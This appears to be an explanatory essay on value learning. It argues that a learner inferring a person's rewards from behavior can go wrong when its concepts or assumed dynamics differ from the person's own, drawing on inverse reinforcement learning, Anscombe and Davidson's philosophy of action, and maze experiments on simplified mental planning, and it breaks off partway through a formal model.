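# Concept mismatch as a source of error when inferring values from behavior

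## How values are inferred from behavior, and what can count as a concept

Value learning is an area of artificial intelligence research on systems that infer what a person wants from what the person does or chooses. Researchers turned to it because attempts to write those wants down as a formal objective tend to go badly. A robot that efficiently pursues a slightly wrong objective can do things its designers never intended. A system of this kind, called a value learner, observes only behavior, which is evidence of what a person wants only given some theory of how wants produce behavior. That theory includes a description of the situation, covering what is there, which things differ from one another, and what each act leads to. Concept mismatch occurs when that description differs from the one the person acts on.

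### From reward to behavior and back

Nora travels home from work every evening from a square where both an express train and a bus stop. Formal work describes her situation using a few terms. A *state* is how things stand at one moment, such as where Nora is and what time it is. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as boarding the train, boarding the bus or waiting. The *dynamics* give the probability of each result of an action in a given state. For example, boarding the six o'clock train might get her to her station by twenty past on nine evenings in ten. The *reward function* assigns a number to outcomes or actions and stands in for what she values. It might subtract a point for every ten minutes of travel and add something for a ride she enjoys. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that are further off. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts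 for about a third as much as the same reward now. Nora's *policy* gives the probability that she takes each action in each state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) sets out these definitions in full. Together, all of these except the policy form what the field calls a Markov decision process.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behavior, the reverse of reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for IRL. They also found that many reward functions fit the same optimal behavior, a difficulty that remains. For example, a reward function that gives zero to everything makes all actions equally good, so it fits any behavior. The true reward is then not *identifiable*,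 meaning that the data and assumptions together do not determine it.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, responded by giving up on a single answer. Their learner assigns a probability to every candidate reward function R and revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(R | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | R) × P(R)

Here P(R), the prior, is the probability the learner gives to R before observing any behavior. P(behavior | R), the likelihood, is the probability that someone with reward R would act as the person did. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by a constant makes the results add up to one. Only the likelihood describes the person's psychology, and the assumption used to calculate it is called the *behavioral model*.

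Two behavioral models matter most. Both need a measure of how good an action is, written Q(s, a): the total discounted reward a person can expect from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible afterwards. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = average over next states s′ of ( R(s, a, s′) + γ × highest Q available in s′ )

where γ is the discount factor and the dynamics supply the weights of the average. The first model is optimal choice, on which the person always takes an action with the highest Q. It is very brittle. Any reward function under which even one observed action was second-best gets a likelihood of zero, so a single absent-minded evening could rule out Nora's real reward for good.

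Boltzmann-rational choice is the softer alternative:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every action a′ open to the person. Better actions are exponentially more likely, and β sets how strongly the person favors them. With β at 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the behavior approaches optimal choice. At β = 1, an action worth two points more than its rival is about seven times as likely. Ramachandran and Amir multiply these probabilities over every observed step to get the likelihood. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies the formula by deriving it as the maximum-entropy distribution (roughly, the one that assumes least) for a person who settles for choices that are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. The formula is still a crude model of human psychology, and it doesn't capture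 people's systematic biases, which are a separate problem.

### Comparisons follow the same pattern

Developers of language models mostly learn from comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and a *reward model*, a network that scores outputs, learns from many such picks. The score then serves to train another system. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction: engineers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust it until the scores make the observed picks as probable as possible. The probability in question comes from the Bradley–Terry model,

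P(first answer preferred) = exp(r₁) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) )

with r₁ and r₂ the two scores. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with two options and β folded into the scores. Adding five points to both scores changes nothing, so only differences between scores carry information.

According to Jeon and colleagues, treating any human act as evidence about reward requires a set of options the person chose from and a mapping from each option to something the reward function can score. In a comparison, the options are the two items shown. In a demonstration, where a person shows a robot how to do a task, they are all the paths the person could have shown. When someone hits a robot's off switch, the options are to hit it or to let the robot carry on. The designer of a comparison knows the options because they set them, but the designer of a system that learns from demonstrations has to guess them,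 and Jeon and colleagues note that a wrong guess can make the inference worse.

### Where the learner's description enters

Suppose Nora's train takes 20 minutes and her bus takes 40, and the learner compares two reward functions. Under the first, Nora cares only about time and loses a point for every ten minutes of travel. Under the second, she loses the same points but gains four for riding the bus, which she enjoys. With β = 1 and no discounting, the probability that she takes the bus on any given evening is 12 percent under the first reward function and 88 percent under the second. If the learner starts with even odds and observes Nora taking the bus three evenings in a row, it ends up assigning more than 99 percent probability to the reward function in which she enjoys the bus.

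Suppose Nora wrongly believes that the express doesn't stop at her station, so she thinks taking it would mean doubling back and travelling for an hour. Under the dynamics she believes in, someone who cares only about travel time would take the bus on 88 percent of evenings. A learner that started from even odds and used Nora's dynamics instead of the real ones would assign only a 59 percent probability to her loving the bus after the same three evenings.

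Observing more evenings does not help the first learner. If Nora minds only the time, she will take the bus on 88 percent of evenings in the long run, which is exactly what the bus-loving reward predicts under the real timetable. The wrong reward function therefore fits her behavior perfectly, and more data cannot reveal the error. The error is in the dynamics inside Q, which the original formulation of IRL takes as given and the learner never estimates. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) objects to this step. The standard likelihood assumes that the person plans with the task's real dynamics, but people often plan with a *construal*, a simplified version of the situation that leaves some distinctions out.

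*Perfect behavioral data* are unlimited, error-free records of what a person does, given how that person understands the situation. In the formal setting, having such data amounts to knowing the person's policy exactly. "Error-free" applies only to the records. Nora may sometimes misjudge trains and board the wrong bus, and a complete log of her doing so is still perfect data. In Skalse and Abate's formulation, g is the process that actually turns a person's reward into behavior, and f is the process the learner assumes. In the limit of infinite data, the learner settles on a reward function that would produce, through f, the same behavior that the true reward produced through g. More data describe the behavior more precisely but do not change f. Any mistake that remains with perfect behavioral data is therefore due to the learner's assumptions or to several reward functions fitting equally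 well.

A person's mistaken beliefs can also distort the values inferred from their comparisons. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person comparing two short clips of an agent on a grid that contains a treasure. In one clip the agent moves to the left edge, away from the treasure, and in the other it moves toward the treasure. The person prefers the first clip because they wrongly believe that an agent leaving on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. If a learner is based on the correct grid and assumes the person's beliefs match it, it can only account for this preference by assigning a large reward to moving left. Marklund and Van Roy propose a model that scores each clip by the reward within it plus the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow. The mistaken belief then affects the estimate instead of the inferred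 reward. They prove that this recovers the person's goals if the person judges clips by imagining one consistent continuation of them, which real annotators may not do.

### Four forms of concept mismatch

In this literature, "concept" covers more than vocabulary. A concept in this sense is a distinction together with the expectations attached to it. Rane and colleagues use the example of a bike lane. Someone who has that concept and is currently using it distinguishes the lane from the rest of the street, expects bicycles to use it and cars to stay out, and knows that standing in it could get them hit. A person can also have a concept without using it when they act. A distinction matters for value learning if it affects behavior, which it can do at four places in the formulas above.

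The person may care about a *feature*, a measurable aspect of the situation, that the learner lacks. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a person pushes a robot's arm down because cups should stay close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate reward functions has a term for distance to the table. Every candidate is wrong, but Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among them, so it can't show that none is right.

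One party may also merge states that the other separates. A pedestrian who doesn't distinguish the bike lane from the sidewalk may stand in the bike lane. To an observer who does distinguish them, the pedestrian seems to have chosen the dangerous spot, and the naïve inference, as Rane and colleagues put it, is that the person is trying to get hit by a bicycle. In other cases the observer merges the states. A kitchen robot with a single category for plates cannot represent why an observant Jewish cook keeps meat plates and dairy plates in separate cupboards.

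People can also have different ideas of what an action does, as in the example of Nora and the train. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) mentions drivers who skid on an icy road because their simplified mental model of the world leaves out how the car will respond. Such behavior can be close to optimal under the dynamics the person assumes but poor under the real ones. Standard IRL doesn't distinguish between the two, so it learns an incorrect reward function.

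The last form concerns which options are available. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that includes both packs in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more. In a subtler case from the paper, a simulated person considers only routes that end at a square labelled "goal", since to people a goal is where one finishes. The robot also considers a route that avoids the lava on the grid but never reaches the goal. When the person demonstrates a long route through lava, the robot assumes they considered and rejected the lava-free route, and it learns a badly wrong reward.

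Freedman and colleagues also gave robots randomly chosen wrong option sets in four small grid worlds. The median loss in performance was zero for every type of error, usually because the robot's beliefs shifted too little to change what it did. Some cases were much worse, though, and in the worst type of error the robot can come to believe the opposite of the truth. These are toy environments with simulated people, so the proportions mean little outside them. Still, the results justify requiring *concept agreement* only on the distinctions that matter to the values being learned, rather than on every distinction a person draws.

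The four forms overlap. One can describe the peanut shopper as missing an option or as holding a false belief about what is on the shelf, and the cook's plates involve a missing feature as much as a merged state. The forms are even harder to tell apart in comparisons of text, because nobody writes down the states. Even so, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that the source of the preference labels, whether annotators, experts or another AI system, helps determine which distinctions a reward model can learn at all.

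The question is whether a value learner must share concepts with the people it learns from before anyone can trust the values or rewards it infers, and whether developers must measure and secure that agreement separately. The oldest argument that it must share them comes from philosophy and concerns what it is to act for a reason. A small formal model then makes the argument concrete, and theorems limit how large the resulting error can be. The empirical evidence includes analyses that separate wrong concepts from wrong assumptions about rationality, studies of people and of robots that lack the relevant features, tests of what large pretrained models already represent, and attempts to measure agreement directly. Mathematics can establish that an error is possible, or how bad it could get, but only experiments can show how often it happens with real people.

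## People act under a description: the philosophical argument

Nora takes the bus home because she mistakenly thinks the express skips her station. Her act can be described as taking the bus or as choosing the slower way home. Both descriptions are true, but she would recognize only the first as what she meant to do. Philosophers were debating cases like this decades before anyone built a system to learn values from behavior.

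### One act, many descriptions

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined an intentional action as one to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the person's reason. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, contrasts asking why a leaf fell with asking why a man left his wife, since only the man can have had a reason.

A person asked why he is doing something may reply "I was not aware I was doing that", and whether the reply is honest depends on how the questioner described the act. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith. His sawing the plank and his sawing Smith's plank are the same act under two descriptions.

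*Anscombe's Intention*, from the University of Notre Dame, reprints Anscombe's best-known example, in which a man works the pump that fills a house's drinking-water tank. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison. The people in the house are party chiefs who are exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner has told the pumper everything, including his hope that better men will take power. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, his muscles contract, the shadow of his arm on a rockery looks like a face from one spot, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. He can give a reason if asked why he is poisoning those people, but if asked why he is tapping out that rhythm, he says he didn't realize he was.

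The descriptions he accepts fall into an order. He moves his arm to pump, pumps to replenish the supply, and replenishes the supply to poison the household. Each description gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the chain of "Why?" questions can often extend beyond what he is doing now and into the future.

In Anscombe's next version of the case, the man knows about the poison but, when asked, says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She holds that this reply is not one of the answers that mark an action as intentional, and then asks whether a man can settle his intentions just by saying what they are. So two pumpers can have the same arm movements, the same knowledge and the same victims, though one wants the deaths and the other wants his wages. An observer could tell them apart only where the two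 aims call for different actions, for instance when someone offers the same wage for pumping clean water next door.

"Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963; reprinted in Davidson 2001, *Essays on Actions and Events*) describes a case in which Donald Davidson flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler to the fact that he is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. His reason for acting explains the action under some of these descriptions but not all of them. He flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light, but it is false that he alerted the prowler because he wanted to turn on the light, even though flipping the switch and alerting the prowler were the same event.

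Davidson therefore holds that a reason explains an action under a description d only if it consists of a favorable attitude toward actions with some property and a belief that this action, under d, has that property. A value learner trying to infer the attitude must also get the belief right. Even then, the attitude may not be something the person would call a value, because Davidson's favorable attitudes range from moral principles to passing fancies. He imagines a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint who never thinks it would be worth doing.

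Anscombe and Davidson disagreed about whether reasons are causes. Anscombe held that a motive is not a cause. Davidson answered that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason, and that only causation can explain the difference between having a reason and acting on it. Inverse reinforcement learning is built on a causal view like Davidson's, since it treats the reward function as a cause of behavior. The argument about descriptions relies only on a view they shared, that an action is intentional under some descriptions and not others.

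### The argument and its premises

1. A full record of behavior fixes what a person did.
2. What the person wants attaches to the act under some description of it.
3. Many descriptions are true of the same behavior.
4. So behavior alone does not fix what the person wants.

Much AI research proceeds as if the conclusion were false. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They collected the papers by following citations to four well-known works, most of them about training on human feedback, so the sample was likely to rely heavily on preferences. Their more telling observation is that researchers have largely adopted from economics the idea that behavior reveals an agent's values, without considering alternatives.

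Premise 1, that the record establishes what a person did, is less secure than it looks. A record of the pumper's arm movements on Monday doesn't include the later deaths, which determine whether he poisoned anyone. Anscombe worried about when he does the poisoning. Davidson proposed an answer to the same sort of puzzle in 1969 and abandoned it in 1985. A value learner faces a practical version of this puzzle. It often has to infer an act's consequences from its own assumed dynamics, and then its list of what the person did depends on its model. The record also depends on someone's choice of description, such as "boarded the bus" rather than "raised her left foot".

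Davidson holds that Mary's one action has several descriptions. Hornsby, a philosopher of action, prefers to say that Mary did several things: she flipped the switch and she turned on the light. Premise 3 then becomes the claim that people do many things at once. The conclusion is unchanged, because the observer still has to find out which of those things Mary wanted to do.

Premise 2 is that wanting attaches to a description. The standard example is Oedipus, who wants to marry Jocasta. She is his mother, but before the wedding he would sincerely deny wanting to marry his mother. Marrying Jocasta is marrying his mother, however, so the distinction in what he wants doesn't appear in what he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* describes a thirsty person who wants water but doesn't want H2O, because they believe H2O is a rat poison.

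According to the encyclopedia, some philosophers, following Nathan Salmon, think this contrast is an illusion, so that whoever wants water also wants H2O. If they are right, ordinary sentences about wanting are less sensitive to description than they sound. Still, the thirsty person will drink from a glass marked "water" and push away one marked "H2O". Any theory that predicts this has to include what the person thinks is in each glass, whether or not it counts that as part of wanting. A value learner has to predict such choices, so for its purposes the premise holds.

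Premise 3 is plainly true of a single act. As Davidson explains, an act happens at a precise moment and in a particular way, while any of an indefinitely large number of acts would have satisfied the want behind it. The premise is much less obviously true of a lifetime of acts, because an observer who sees someone act in enough different situations can rule out most of the descriptions that fit any one act. If the sawyer is handed a piece of pine and keeps sawing, for example, he wasn't trying to saw oak in particular. Some finer differences are harder to settle. In Davidson's example, James goes to church to please his mother, and an observer who knows this still can't tell whether he enjoys pleasing her or considers it his duty.

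Variety has a limit, though, as the story of Oedipus shows. His behavior is excellent evidence that he doesn't want to marry his mother. He grew up in Corinth believing that the queen there was his mother. When an oracle told him he would marry his mother, he fled the city. His flight is evidence of his horror only to an observer who knows what he believed. An observer who knows his real parentage, and assumes he knows it too, would see him leave a woman who is no relation and travel to the city where his mother lives. This observer would misread other episodes from his life in the same way, so seeing more of them wouldn't help.

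### Gavagai

The three premises don't quite establish the conclusion, because someone could accept all of them and still hold that behavior, observed for long enough, also reveals the description a person acts under. The classic reason to doubt this is W. V. O. Quine's argument about translation in *Word and Object* (1960), which Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) apply to AI systems in *Concept Alignment*.

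In Quine's example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", and whatever the speaker does will fit all three. More pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but the word for "same" also needs translating, and the linguist can adjust that translation to fit any of the three readings. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which reading is right.

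The argument about wants doesn't need a claim as strong as Quine's. It needs only the premise that the evidence fits more than one reading. Quine's own alternatives are harmless to a value learner, because wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, and a machine that fetched one would fetch the other. The dangerous readings are those that fit everything observed so far but differ in new situations. Suppose "gavagai" covered only rabbits that custom allowed people to hunt that season. A helper that took the word to mean "rabbit" would do well until the season changed.

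### Attributing belief, meaning and desire together

Davidson extended Quine's example of the linguist into a general account of how people understand each other, which he called radical interpretation and developed in a series of papers in the 1970s. The interpreter starts out knowing neither what the speaker means nor what the speaker believes, and needs each to work out the other. In one of his examples, a companion watches a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. (Both are two-masted boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands.) Either the companion has misjudged the position of the mast or he uses "yawl" for what others call a ketch. The remark fits both explanations, but the second is more likely if he has good eyesight and a clear view.

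Once a person acts, her desires are also entangled with her beliefs. Suppose someone pays a dollar for a raffle ticket and would pay no more. If she thinks only about the average payoff, her estimated chance of winning multiplied by the prize's value to her equals one dollar. She might see a one-in-ten chance at something worth ten dollars, or an even chance at something worth two. From her choice we can infer only the product of the probability and the value.

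This knot isn't hopeless. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, found a way to untie it by offering people bets. Take someone who prefers prize A to prize B, and an event E whose probability in her eyes is p. Offer her a choice between "A if E happens, B if not" and "B if E happens, A if not". If she doesn't care which she gets, then

p U(A) + (1 − p) U(B) = p U(B) + (1 − p) U(A)

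where U is how much she values a prize. This rearranges to (2p − 1)(U(A) − U(B)) = 0. She does prefer A, so p must be one half. With one event of known probability in hand, Ramsey could compare bets to put her prizes on a scale, and then use the prizes to measure her other beliefs.

The method assumes that she picks whatever has the highest expected value and that she understands the bets as the experimenter does. Davidson pointed out that the second assumption is about meaning. If she takes "E" to be a different event, her choices will still produce orderly numbers, but they will be about the wrong event. People also don't usually choose among specially designed bets in everyday life.

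### What charity supplies

Davidson's way into the circle was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and, by the interpreter's own standards, mostly right about the world. Davidson thought interpretation requires this assumption. If an interpreter finds nearly everything a creature believes to be false or incoherent, there is little reason to think the interpreter has found its beliefs, or that it has any. The introduction to *Essays on Actions and Events* also makes a norm of rationality central to attributing intentions and desires.

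Charity gives the interpreter a starting point and rules out many silly pairings of belief and desire. The pumper's movements are consistent with the theory that he believes he is ringing church bells and wants to summon a congregation, but charity excludes that theory because he can see the pump.

The principle of charity misleads when the person really is wrong, because even if most of a person's beliefs are true, any particular one may be false. The standard likelihood in inverse reinforcement learning applies the principle in its most extreme form by assuming that everyone knows the true dynamics. Treating a mistaken person as fully informed leads to very uncharitable conclusions about what they want. An observer who assumed that Oedipus knew who his parents were would have to conclude that he wanted to marry his mother.

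Judging agreement "by the interpreter's own lights" also causes trouble. When a person draws a distinction that the interpreter lacks, a charitable interpreter will substitute its own nearest concept and conclude that it agrees with the person. The kitchen robot has a single category for plates, so however charitably it interprets the observant cook, it will conclude that the cook wants plates in cupboards and uses two cupboards for no apparent reason.

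Richard Grandy, another philosopher of language, proposed a repair in 1973, often called the principle of humanity. Interpreters should attribute the beliefs, including the mistakes, that a person in that position would naturally have. A Corinthian couple took Oedipus in as an infant and raised him as their own, so he would naturally believe they were his parents. An interpreter who attributes that mistake to him will conclude that he was the decent man he thought he was. This policy seems clearly better, but it also requires the interpreter to have a theory of which mistakes come naturally to whom, and nobody can infer that theory from the behavior in question.

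### Wanting things that exist in a model

In the examples so far, the person was wrong about an ordinary fact, such as a timetable or a parent. The problem is deeper when the things a person cares about are themselves part of that person's picture of the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, a post on an AI alignment forum, Wentworth (2020) asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, but ghosts don't exist.

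Wentworth models a person as an ideal reasoner with a picture of the world made of many variables. Most of them are latent, meaning the person infers them and never observes them directly. For example, light hits the eye, and the person infers trees, cars and other people's moods from it. Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about latent variables, and about their true state rather than the person's estimate of it. If someone hopes that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, that hope is either fulfilled or not, even if they never find out.

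The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that adopts the person's model inherits its errors, but an AI that uses a better model may find that nothing in it corresponds to what the person values. Wentworth sees hope in some cases. For example, "tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the planet, and an alien could discover that information about one tree helps predict what others are like.

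In his opening example, an AI shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks the person to rank them. A genocide is taking place in some of those worlds, and the person ranks a world low whenever a news photograph shows a mass grave. In the other worlds with a genocide, nobody notices it. The AI may wrongly infer that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. Having the person rank the AI's possible actions instead doesn't solve the problem. The person can't foresee all the effects of an action, and some actions may not fit the person's model of the world, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern person's model.

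The same setup yields a second gap, which doesn't depend on false beliefs. Suppose a person's total value is u₁, for the happiness of people she meets, plus u₂, for the happiness of strangers she will never affect. When she compares two actions, u₂ contributes the same amount to each and cancels. Her choices therefore reveal nothing about u₂, though she may care a great deal about those strangers. Because people care about much more than their actions can demonstrate, an AI must predict the rest from a limited sample, a task de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

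Nine years before Wentworth's post, de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described a problem similar to the pointers problem that arises within a single agent. He uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of what the world contains. For example, an agent whose ontology is classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. Its designers then upgrade its ontology to quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The goal no longer refers to anything in the model, and the agent can't plan until the goal is translated into the new ontology.

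De Blanc proposes building a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one, and giving each new state the value of the old states it maps to. A second map runs from the old states to the new. A program adjusts both maps until each model, with states translated through them, predicts the other's behavior and sensory readings as closely as possible. He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five. The best map from ten runs matched the ends to the ends and split the middle position about evenly between the two old inner ones. The right-hand end got a value of 1 and every other position got 0, which is what most people would say the values should be.

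De Blanc's example uses an easy goal. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second position from the left, his published numbers would give a value of 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the new middle one, which the old goal did not cover. The 0.5 might be right, but that depends on why anyone wanted the agent in the second position, and the map contains only the structure of the two models. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. He adds that humans go through these crises too, and that designers should find out how people reinterpret their values in a crisis.

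### Could a complete description of the world replace all the others?

A natural objection is that these problems all come from coarse descriptions. A complete state of the world, with every detail specified, determines whether any description is true. If the reward function is defined over complete states, wanting something under a description is a special case in which the reward is 1 in every state where the description holds and 0 elsewhere. On this view, descriptions are convenient, but a sufficiently thorough value learner could do without them.

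This is partly right, since a want that depends on how things are described can still be represented as a reward function, provided that it concerns something real. But that doesn't help anyone find the function. A hundred yes-or-no details give more than 10³⁰ complete states, and no two of Nora's evenings share one. To learn from Monday what she will want on Tuesday, the learner must treat the two evenings as alike in the respects that matter to her, which again means using a description.

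Giving a learner the complete state of the environment also doesn't stop it from misjudging what people believe. The state includes the fact that Jocasta is Oedipus's mother, and a learner that assumes Oedipus knows this will wrongly infer that he wanted to marry his mother, a mistake it would not make if it knew nothing about his family. No one has access to the complete state, either. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) grants that a utility function defined directly on the state of the environment would be ideal, but calls it impossible because agents have no direct access to their environments. They have only models, and errors in the model become errors in the utility. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggests that designers specify the things they care about by descriptions, which the agent then matches to objects in the model it has learned. Wentworth replies that people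 had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

### People read each other's goals all the time

The more serious objection is that if behavior didn't determine wants, nobody could tell what anyone else wanted, yet people do tell, every day. Anscombe would have agreed. In a passage that Speaks quotes, she resists the idea that intentions are purely inner and that what a man actually does is the last thing to consider in looking for them, when she thinks it should be the first. If somebody sits with a book open, turning pages, then "he is reading" describes both what he does and, almost always, what he intends.

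She and the argument can both be right, because the conclusion concerns behavior *alone*. An observer who sees that a man is reading already has the concept of reading, and so does the man. Human observers also have similar bodies and senses to the people they watch, share a language with them, and can ask when they are puzzled. Asking doesn't always settle the matter, because the answer needs interpreting too and, as Speaks points out, people sometimes deceive themselves about why they act. Observers are less successful when they have less in common with the people they watch. Rane, Bruna and colleagues mention young children who watch someone pour the same amount of juice into two glasses and think the tall, thin one holds more than the short, wide one. An adult who divided the juice equally and saw a child grab the tall glass might think the child wanted more than a fair share, or liked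 tall glasses. The child may only be trying to get what looks like a decent amount.

The objection does succeed against one use of the argument. Even if behavior alone doesn't determine what people want, it doesn't follow that machines can't learn what people want, since people often learn this about each other, and experimenters have measured how well they do it. The human example leaves open whether a given machine has enough of the same concepts. Rane, Bruna and colleagues go further than the four-line argument and hold that developers must align concepts before they can even attempt to align values.

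The philosophical argument contains no quantities. Oedipus shows that one false belief can make a decent man's conduct look like evidence of a monstrous wish, but we can't infer from a single case how often this happens. Most of the descriptions that an observer might confuse will always apply to the same acts, as "sawing oak" and "sawing a plank" do for a man who only ever saws oak planks, and a learner that picks the wrong one will do no harm. Others immediately apply to different acts, and confusing them does great harm. Telling the two kinds apart requires specific states, a specific false belief and a computable likelihood.

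## A worked model in which the wrong concept gives the wrong value

If an observer could attribute any picture of the world to Oedipus, any wish could explain his conduct. A calculation therefore needs an account of which incomplete pictures people plan with. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) proposes one, called *value-guided construal*. It holds that people simplify a situation before they plan in it, and that they choose the simplification by weighing the quality of the resulting plan against the effort of keeping the simplification in mind. Rane and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that paper, built their model of concept mismatch on this account.

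### Choosing what to leave out

In this theory, a construal is a selection of causes and their effects. Ho and colleagues use the example of a living room, where pulling on the coffee table moves it and backing into the couch stops you. Someone who thinks about the table but forgets the couch will make a plan that works in the room she imagines, but in the real room she will stumble over the couch.

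Each cause-and-effect relationship is a function φ that gives a number between 0 and 1 to every combination of state, action and next state. The number is near 0 for combinations that the relationship excludes, such as walking through the couch. A construal c is a set of these relationships, and multiplying them together gives the dynamics the person plans with:

P_c(s′ | s, a) ∝ product of φ(s′ | s, a) over every φ in c

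Leaving the couch out of c removes its factor from the product, so the planned path can run straight through the couch. This simplifies the dynamics but keeps the states, actions and reward function the same as in the real situation.

Let π_c be the best policy under the simplified dynamics, and let U(π_c) be the total reward that this policy earns, on average, under the real ones. The value of the representation is then

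VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where C(c), the effort, is just the number of relationships in c. In the mazes that Ho and colleagues used to test the theory, each step costs one point and so does each obstacle the person keeps in mind. An obstacle is therefore worth representing, roughly, if forgetting it would cost more than one extra step.

The theory doesn't require people to find the best construal every time. They choose one with probability

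P(c) ∝ exp( VOR(c) / α )

which is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to what a person thinks about instead of what she does. Ho and colleagues set α to 0.1 for the predictions they registered in advance. At that value a construal one point better than another is about 22,000 times as likely. Adding up the probabilities of all the construals that contain a given obstacle gives the chance that the person has that obstacle in mind.

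### How well the theory fits people

In the first experiment, 161 people recruited online moved a dot to a goal through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles and a fixed wall in the middle. After each maze they rated, on an eight-point scale, how aware they had been of each obstacle. The obstacles that the theory predicted people would probably have in mind were mostly the ones they reported noticing. A match this close would happen by chance about two times in a million.

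Awareness ratings are weak evidence because they depend on people looking back on their own planning, so Ho and colleagues tried other measures. For 162 further participants, the obstacles vanished at the first move, so they had to plan the whole route beforehand. Another 156 worked on four mazes with obstacles that affect the choice of route but lie far from the best one, and half of this group had to say which of two positions an obstacle had occupied. In the last two experiments, with 167 and 179 people, obstacles stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over them, so the researchers could record what people looked at while planning. The theory predicted the responses in every case, even after the researchers allowed for what people remembered when they had only looked at the mazes, or only followed a trail of breadcrumbs through them, without planning.

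Some of the match arises because people remember what they walk past. Ho and colleagues put ten rival predictors into the same statistical model and removed them one at a time. In the first experiment, removing the predictor for an obstacle's distance from the participant's path worsened the fit about twice as much as removing value-guided construal. In the mazes with important but distant obstacles, removing value-guided construal worsened the fit more, and distance from the path hardly mattered for the accuracy of people's recall. These mazes are the best evidence for the theory because the two explanations make different predictions there.

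A more basic objection concerns how Ho and colleagues computed their predictions. They planned with every possible set of obstacles (128 sets for seven obstacles) and scored each plan in the real maze. They say plainly that this is not meant to describe how people think. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) points out that it could hardly do so, because finding the best simplification this way takes more work than planning with everything included. In the paper's alternative, a person imagines moving along a route, looks a step ahead, and adds an obstacle to the mental picture only when they run into it.

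Chen and colleagues reanalyzed the original data and got a better fit with their just-in-time model. In the two experiments with hidden obstacles, its predictions correlated with what people uncovered at 0.88 and 0.95, against 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. The two models predicted people's memory of the obstacles about equally well. To separate the models, Chen and colleagues designed a task in which people predicted where a falling ball would land. Some obstacles deflected the ball without changing which bucket it ended up in. Value-guided construal implies that people should ignore these obstacles, but people remembered them well. Across that experiment, the predictions of value-guided construal correlated with people's memory at −0.65, and the just-in-time model's predictions correlated at 0.84.

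Two people with the same goal and the same map may also plan with different construals. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) found that people tended to notice an obstacle if they had noticed the ones next to it, whether or not it mattered to the route. Averaging the theory's predictions over a "spotlight" three squares wide improved the fit in all three of the paper's datasets. The effect of neighboring obstacles was strong in some participants and almost absent in others.

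None of this work suggests that people consider everything when they plan. The dispute is over what they leave out. A value learner must include some assumption about this, because the correct interpretation of a person's behavior depends on which construals are likely.

### Two unknowns instead of one

Where standard IRL computes P(R | behavior), Rane and colleagues compute the probability of each *pair* of a reward function and a construal:

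P(R, c | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | R, c) × P(R, c)

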